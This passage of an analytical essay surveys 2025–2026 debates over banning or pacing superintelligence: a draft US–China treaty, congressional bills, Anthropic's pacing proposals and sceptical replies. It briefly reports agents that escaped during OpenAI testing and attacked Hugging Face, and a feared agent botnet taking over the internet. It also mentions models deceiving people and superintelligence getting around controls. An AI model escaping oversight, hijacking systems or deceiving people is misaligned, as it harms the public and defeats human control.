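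Officials would enforce these limits under Article IX by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this feasible. They cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent, because it makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it. The precedent is shaky because American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

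### Who would rule, and by what force

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others. The Council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Only the Council could amend the treaty, while other countries could make suggestions. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that it reflects where power over AI lies and lets the rules change quickly. The arrangement fits badly with the demand for public consent, though, because two governments could rewrite obligations that applied to everyone else.

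The draft has an odd gap, because Washington or Beijing could block an inspection of its own sites. Under Article X, a state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's request, up to 20 times a year, but the Council must agree on each inspection by consensus. If one government blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the treaty would promise protection and asylum.

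Article XII also allows any member with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence to take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must explain its purpose publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical and stop once the threat has ended, and it may not annex territory. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action but does not have to approve it first.

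States that never joined could be attacked on the same terms, and members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. The drafters justify such attacks by appealing to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Many international lawyers would dispute that reading, since Article 51 refers to an armed attack and a training run is not one. Scher and colleagues reply that an open threat deters better than a vague one and allows the treaty to set limits on force. They cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but both founders of this treaty have them, and a promise not to retaliate would be hardest to keep if one of them bombed the other.

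A state would gain little freedom by leaving the treaty. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After that, it could still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch one possible route. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them before the full treaty took effect. Governments would use the time gained to work on alignment and on problems such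 as mass unemployment, with safe superintelligence as the final stage. This gradual approach is more plausible politically, but it loses some of the argument's urgency. Chips would spread and training methods would improve during the early talks, and Scher and colleagues warn that both would make a later halt harder to enforce.

### Costs, tyranny and secret projects

The authors acknowledge that under a halt people would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that the halt might last for decades. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable.

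Scher and colleagues concede critics' point that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers, and that a ban could therefore lead to tyranny. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous. A private company would probably build the first superintelligence, and if it obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from ruling permanently. The treaty's powers could be narrow, transparent and subject to the control of several governments. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

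This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off would compare the treaty's surveillance with ordinary life in a democracy, and the treaty would look much worse. The reply also appeals to a danger that Yudkowsky and Soares consider unreal under current methods, since they don't believe that anyone who built a superintelligence would control it.

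A ban might also drive development into secret state laboratories. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, think a large secret project would be hard to conceal because it would need thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and many skilled people, some of whom might fear extinction enough to report it. They are less confident about detecting a small team working on a new kind of AI that needed only common hardware. They also accept that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. By their own account, then, the treaty could delay superintelligence but could not guarantee that nobody ever builds it.

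### How a ban would end

The 2025 statement and the draft treaty both allow for the prohibition to end. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest several possible conditions, including years of success in alignment research, expert consensus on its methods and strong controls on misuse.

Existing treaties offer little guidance on when an agreement should end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined major arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None sets criteria for when the agreement itself should end. They mostly cover what happens when a single state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

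Finke proposes four tests for a condition that would relax the limits:

- **Accuracy:** it should track whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** it should leave governments enough control over their own affairs that they don't prefer to cheat.
- **Verifiability:** everyone should be able to tell when somebody has met it.
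- **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked in earlier agreements.

Finke also ranks them in that order of importance, and they conflict with each other. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it has nothing to do with safety, and developers could spend the wait preparing to restart. A period without AI accidents would be more informative, but someone who wanted the ban to continue could cause one deliberately. Good behaviour by today's systems would also be weak evidence of how stronger ones would behave. A council of experts could make a subtler judgement, but governments might not want to let it decide.

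Finke recommends a compromise that would apply the limits for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the member states could not agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members might need to respond to an outsider that was catching up.

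The plan would probably attract more governments than an open-ended ban, but it conflicts with the 2025 statement because the limits could lapse if member states failed to agree on extending them, even without scientific consensus or public support for going ahead. A prohibitionist would want the limits to stay in place until the members agreed to lift them. But then a single state could keep the ban in force after the danger had passed, which might deter governments from signing. Scher and colleagues also doubt that five years would be long enough to solve alignment.

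### The demand reaches legislatures

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought the idea to the US Congress with a bill in September 2026. In March, Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the new bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems.

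*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, adds that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using policies such as export controls to prevent it abroad.

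The definition of superintelligence is the bill's least settled part. The summary that Sanders and Casar released covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI able to disempower humanity. Most researchers call a system that only matches people AGI, and a court might find that some current models already qualify. Cappelletti, describing the bill at its unveiling on September 23, mentions only systems that exceed human ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. The wording could decide whether the permanent ban applies to products already on sale.

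The ban is stricter than the 2025 statement's because it sets no conditions for being lifted. It would also bind American developers whether or not other countries followed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, which is why they insist on a global agreement.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the press that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". But Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, gave its supporters a new argument by publishing an essay saying that superintelligence was arriving. *Meta's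 AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reports that lawmakers quoted him within hours to press for a ban. Wang had warned that people could hardly keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", but someone who wanted constraints short of a ban could also accept that warning.

In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. In late September, world leaders at the UN called for slower and better coordinated AI development. The Future of Life Institute's Anthony Aguirre welcomed this in a *Statement* (2026) but said the situation was urgent and required practical solutions.

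Polls suggest that the public is more sympathetic to prohibition than most governments are, although the answers depend on the question. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 60% of British adults favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. A Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults later that year found that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. In an April 2023 survey of Americans by Elsey and Moss, 51% supported and 25% opposed a pause on some AI research, which is a much weaker measure than a prohibition.

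Advocacy groups paid for the two polls about a ban, and Finke notes that data from most countries is sparse. The headline figures also don't show how many people would still want a ban if China refused to join, or if the ban delayed a treatment they needed.

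## The case for slowing down together, with a pause only if it is global

Many of the people who build frontier AI say any pause must include China. They accept that the danger is real but argue that a company or country that stopped alone would let less careful rivals take the lead and leave the world no safer. They therefore want governments and companies to develop ways to slow down together. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publicly adopted this position in 2026, and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta supported parts of it.

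### An option to pause

Anthropic set out its conditions for a slowdown on June 4 in *When AI Builds Itself*. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). Anthropic warned that AI systems might start building their own successors and that people could then lose control of them. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier work while alignment research and social institutions caught up, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*.

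Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause would require "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop on the same terms. In practice, this meant above all that American and Chinese companies would have to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify, as CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) explains. Anthropic warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026).

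Anthropic promised rather little. *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (Arab News, 2026) reports that it planned to convene talks with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI firms. *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a 'Pause' in AI Development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) notes that it also said it would "take actions" to help build the systems that a credible pause needs, but did not specify those actions. Neither promise slowed its own work. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. The two positions are closer than they sound, since no company could inspect a Chinese laboratory without help from governments.

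In July, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that eventually drew more than 1,200 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated.

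The open letter from frontier lab employees is a request for preparation. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories did not yet ask anyone to change the pace of development. A government could grant the request in full by paying for research on verification and starting talks, without requiring anything of the companies. The modest wording let people with quite different views sign. In comments published with the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Dean Ball, another signatory, said he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress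 "still much faster than even today's rate".

The US government could already interrupt a model's release. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. But the government made these decisions with few rules and little transparency, and it had no way to slow every company at once.

### Three steps towards a slower frontier

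On September 12, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies now had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The July attack on Hugging Face had also shown him what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

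Amodei also explained why he had not supported the 2023 pause letter. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The Internet Governance Project's sceptical *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that the disasters people feared in 2023 have not happened. Amodei's explanation partly answers this objection, since he can agree about 2023 and still say that the situation has changed.

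His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
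3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that this is possible and that they can verify compliance.

Only the first step included a commitment, and only Anthropic made it. The company has since begun working with such evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29, encourages similar arrangements across the industry. Amodei admits that some forms of the second step would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third step depends entirely on governments. He later described it as seeking cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls in place.

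Endorsements came quickly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had already delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) adds that Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours. None of the three accepted a timetable or a limit in these statements. Altman and Amodei both addressed the UN Security Council on September 23, the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence, but speeches to the Council do not bind companies or states.

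The second step raises a problem of legitimacy. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier policy proposal by Amodei, warns that other countries are unlikely to cooperate with a system that advanced economies have designed without them. A group that claims authority because its members are democratic also weakens that claim by excluding others from rulemaking. Amodei could answer that a few countries have most of the frontier companies and that a small group can act sooner. Those advantages would help with domestic limits, but the third step still needs the consent of governments that had no part in the second.

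### A speed limit in law

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on November 30 and moved from voluntary steps to legislation. He proposed five principles for an American law:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
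3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent fully automated recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Companies could still use AI systems for routine engineering, such as making chips run more efficiently, as they have for several years. The aim is to give people time to study a model before it helps make the next one.

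Anthropic has started to slow its own development in more limited ways. As an experiment, it adopted a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yang (2026) reports in the Chinese article *Unless the World Pauses AI Research Together, We Won't Stop Either* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from core development to safety, alignment and monitoring.

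In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives median estimates of how much time these measures would gain. He considers two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
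|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay has a much smaller effect. Lifland's model estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run is on hold. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. His figures are very uncertain and depend on his group's view of how fast AI will speed up its own development.

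Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks. A delay can erase much of a company's lead over its competitors and still give the world almost no extra time. If so, that is good evidence for the industry's claim that restraint by one company sets that company back and achieves little. It is also evidence that the proposed law is too weak for its purpose. Even the 90-day wait would fall well short of the one or two years Amodei hopes to gain, so most of the extra time would have to come from the fifth principle, the least developed of the five.

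Lifland reports that Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. Amodei's rule lets a careful company continue, but somebody must judge whether its safety measures are good enough, which is hard because the science of risk assessment is still poor. A cap avoids that judgement but slows companies whose work is safe.

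### A pause that includes China

In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later, on December 6, he said that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause alone, but that he would support a verifiable global pause that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He rated the chances of China joining as "very low" and added, "but we should try" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*).

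The two statements are hard to reconcile completely. In November he had given three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. A verified pause that included China would remove only the first reason. Perhaps he would accept delaying the benefits if nobody gained an advantage from it. But he doubts that a pause would last, and EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he prefers a broader set of measures to slow AI worldwide.

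These measures include national regulation, chip export controls, better laboratory security and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Amodei also suggested negotiating limits on military uses of AI, such as deadly biological weapons, and thought that Beijing might slow development if AI threatened Communist Party rule. The Korean report *The US Alone Must Not Stop AI Development* (Jeong, 2026) says he expected the measures to provide at least one or two years for safety work.

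Democracies would gain much of that time by holding China back and then using their larger lead to work on safety. His slowdown therefore depends less on a treaty than the word "global" suggests. But denying China technology may make it less willing to join the pause he says he would support.

### Does the condition postpone action forever?

Prohibitionists object that a promise to pause once China agrees may never take effect. Until China agrees, the promise requires nothing of Anthropic. If Amodei is right that the chances of agreement are very low, the companies will probably keep working towards the systems they warn about.

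Yet many prohibitionists, including Scher and colleagues, also insist on a global agreement. The disagreement is mainly about what to do while governments negotiate. Amodei would continue development at a slower pace. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate as hard as possible. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

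Lifland's plan would make an American offer more credible, because the United States would already be accepting the drawbacks of a pause. But treaties usually take years, and the American lead, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months, might be gone before the talks got far. The plan therefore needs either quick negotiations or the other measures he proposes for slowing China.

The deeper disagreement is over how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a great difference, and the democracies might gain that much time from their lead and from export controls. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If Lifland is right, no domestic speed limit would be enough, and an international agreement becomes essential, however unlikely it is. Amodei answers that he still believes people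 can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say what evidence would change his mind, so outsiders cannot easily hold him to that commitment.

### What the companies did

Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models within days of the September calls. Their defenders can fairly reply that this was consistent with what they had proposed. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Ball expected progress to remain faster than it is now. But this makes the proposal hard to test. If a company can slow down while still releasing better models rapidly, only someone with access to its plans can tell whether it has slowed down. That is a good reason for embedded evaluators, and a reason to doubt any claim of restraint they have not confirmed.

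Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is more awkward for the company. In 2023 it had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge four months before it called for an option to pause. The argument it made in June applies here too, since a careful company that stops alone may fall behind. But the episode supports critics who say that voluntary promises fail once keeping them hurts the company, and the 14-day wait is also voluntary.

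Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the record mixed. He also criticises Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top": a leading company adopts good practices, and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the better practices don't justify the faster development, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low for superintelligence.

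### The charge of self-interest

Each call for restraint came at a convenient time for Anthropic's investors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the June report appeared days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Amodei's second essay came less than two weeks after the shares began trading. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Trent calls the proposal a "moat", a barrier that protects established companies from new competitors.

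Amodei's interests could influence what he proposes. A slower race might preserve Anthropic's position, and a large company can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. But Musk and Altman support the plan even though their companies were trying to overtake the leader, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply protect the leader. Their support is weaker evidence against the suspicion that established companies as a group want to keep newcomers out. A company can also profit from a rule that the public needs anyway, so the possibility of self-interest is a reason to examine the plan's details more closely than its supporters' motives.

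Karpf's criticism of the details is stronger. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited in by a company can report a problem, but they don't have that power behind them.

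Amodei's November proposals address part of this. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company could endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Under his proposals, the government could block dangerous models, states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal rules could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. These rules would constrain Anthropic, and a company that only wanted a friendly regulator probably wouldn't ask for all of them. But until a legislature adopts them, Anthropic decides for itself how long to wait between models.

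## The case against a global halt

People oppose a global halt for different reasons, so a good answer to one opponent may not address another's objection. Some doubt that anyone understands the risk of extinction well enough to base policy on it. Others take the danger seriously but expect a halt to make the world less free or even less safe. The US government and some strategists put national power first. They would rather keep a lead, or threaten any rival that tries to gain a decisive one, than trust other countries to stop.

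### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies while people stayed in charge. They expect AI to keep improving, but they doubt that a sudden jump in its abilities would change the world just as suddenly.

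Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. These stages are slow. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Progress is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered its games in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of trial and improvement because developers could not let them learn by crashing.

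Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capability will probably rise indefinitely, but they think people can control how much power a system gets by limiting its access, monitoring it and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They also argue that a system that took orders too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. Prohibitionists consider such controls hopeless for a superintelligence, which they expect to get around any barrier.

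Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk is zero. They think it resembles the risk from YR4, an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the matter. Measurements can't settle the chance of nuclear war, because it depends on how events unfold. Until research settles whether misalignment is a real risk, they argue, a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

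They prefer a policy of resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. It includes early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. Against phishing, they trust email filters and browser warnings more than safeguards inside the model, because a model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether its user is a marketer or a thief. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, because one flaw would expose everyone if they all relied on the same few models, and a single leak could defeat the restriction. They admit that some of their proposals, such as releasing models openly, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared.

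### How the argument has fared in 2026

Adoption at work has been fairly slow, as they predicted. They cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. Two years later, Gallup (2026) found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that only 16% of US employees used AI at work every day.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion has done worse. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is only a mild sacrifice, so the prediction may still hold if read strictly, but their broader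 view that human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible looks wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis would hold even if AI could recursively improve itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system and it could not remove them by redesigning itself. Narayanan (2026) was more guarded in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defending the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one that self-improvement might cause.

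By November he was helping to found a research organisation partly to measure such progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that AI has improved rapidly at tasks with easily checked results but still does badly at open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced in their first tests. These results are compatible with Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development, since an agent can save a researcher months of coding without being able to choose a good research question.

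The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, yet OpenAI was still testing the agents that escaped. They could reply that giving an agent a path to the internet is a kind of deployment. That seems fair, but then a dangerous deployment can happen inside a laboratory in an afternoon, and the decades that hospitals and factories take to adopt AI would not protect anyone from it. Their 2025 essay also excludes military AI, so it does not address the fear of war.

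Critics object most strongly to the argument about human bottlenecks. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) reports not having heard a reason why AI could not do any given human task, including managing other AIs. If it could, slow human organisations might no longer limit the pace of change. Supporters of binding rules can also accept most of the resilience programme and write it into a treaty. In the asteroid analogy, a government told of a 2% chance of impact would want more measurements, but it might sensibly start work on a way to deflect the asteroid before it had them.

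### Attention to present harms

In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues responded in the magazine Noema to the one-sentence extinction statement. They argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year, so making extinction from AI a global priority would take effort away from addressing surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They compared the case for priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes even a tiny chance of hell outweigh everything else. People do not set priorities that way. For example, they spend little on asteroid defence although an asteroid could kill everyone.

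They also doubted that a rogue AI could cause extinction by itself. One species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing the environment. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a system that killed everyone would destroy itself too, unless machines already ran the mines, power stations and chip factories. Automating all of these would take a long time, and each step would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the BBC in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one.

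Prohibitionists answer that engineers made jets safe by studying crashes, and that a failed superintelligence would leave nobody to study it. The comparison with Pascal's wager works only if the chance of extinction is tiny, and many of the statement's signatories deny that it is. The point about attention is partly right, since Richards and colleagues note that limits on the open release of models, which might help against a rogue system, could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. But the two agendas often overlap, and signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines suggested bans that serve both.

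### When the cure looks worse

Someone can believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still oppose a halt, because enforcing one could also lead to an existential catastrophe. A worldwide limit on compute needs an enforcer, and the essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* warns that whoever controlled the world's compute could create a permanent authoritarian society. Advocates often present a halt as accepting a delay in AI's benefits, including treatments that some patients will not live to receive, in exchange for a much lower risk of extinction. The essay objects that this comparison omits the risk from the controls themselves, which grows if countries introduce them while democracy is declining.

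Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports restraint but describes how it could go wrong. He works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity. He separates "red-lighting", which stops all further progress, from "green-lighting", which allows the next step once it is safe enough. An international body that gave green lights would have to evaluate each country's systems, which he thinks would be difficult without sharing secret algorithms among rivals. Governments would resist, and the arrangement might concentrate AI development in one central institution. A simple ban may therefore be easier to run than one that lets development continue once it is safe enough. He also fears that a poorly designed agreement could give authoritarian governments an advantage.

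Secret development would become easier over time. Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot readily tell whether a few researchers have found a better training method. Carlsmith points out that as methods improve, developers can do more with any compute outside the controls. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as chips, which would slow these improvements but require more intrusive surveillance.

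A halt could also delay progress and then let it happen all at once, a problem known in AI policy as an "overhang". Suppose a pause stops large training runs while factories go on making chips. If the stock of chips doubled each year, developers would have eight times as much compute after three years. They could then skip several levels of capability, and nobody would have experience with the systems in between. This is a serious objection to a short pause that covers only training and ends on a fixed date, but a much weaker one to a halt that also limits chip production or that members lift gradually.

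Carlsmith himself replies to people who admit that humanity might need a halt to survive. If they oppose every form of restraint, he writes, then in cases where a halt is needed, "our plan is to die". He wants governments to start "building the brakes" now so that they can halt development later if the evidence gets worse. Critics of concentrated power will object that these brakes are the controls they fear.

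*Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* suggests that the further AI spreads and the cheaper training becomes, the more invasive and less effective later enforcement will be. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres today would intrude much less on ordinary life than searching for small machines in ten years. That is a good reason to introduce controls early if they must come eventually, but it won't persuade anyone who expects never to need them.

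### Can safety measures make the disaster bigger?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, offer a stranger objection, which they treat partly as a puzzle. A climber who is certain to fall has got four feet off the ground and asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling, so it would only make the fall worse. They argue that AI may be in the same position:

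1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI can be expected to have at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not try to make AI safer. One objection is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety requires very fine control, which causing damage does not. Even if AI helped equally with safety and with causing damage, the danger would sometimes briefly outpace the safeguards, and a single such lapse might be enough to cause a disaster.

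The argument depends almost entirely on the certainty of failure in premise 1. In an invented example, an unprotected system is sure to fail and kill 10,000 people, while safety measures allow a stronger system whose failure would kill a million. If the stronger system is also sure to fail, the measures raise the expected death toll 100-fold. But if they cut its chance of failure to 0.5%, the expected toll falls to 5,000. Safety measures are worthwhile whenever they reduce the chance of failure by a larger factor than they increase the damage. Cappelen and colleagues could answer that even a small yearly chance of failure makes failure nearly certain over a long enough period, which is true if the yearly chance does not keep falling.

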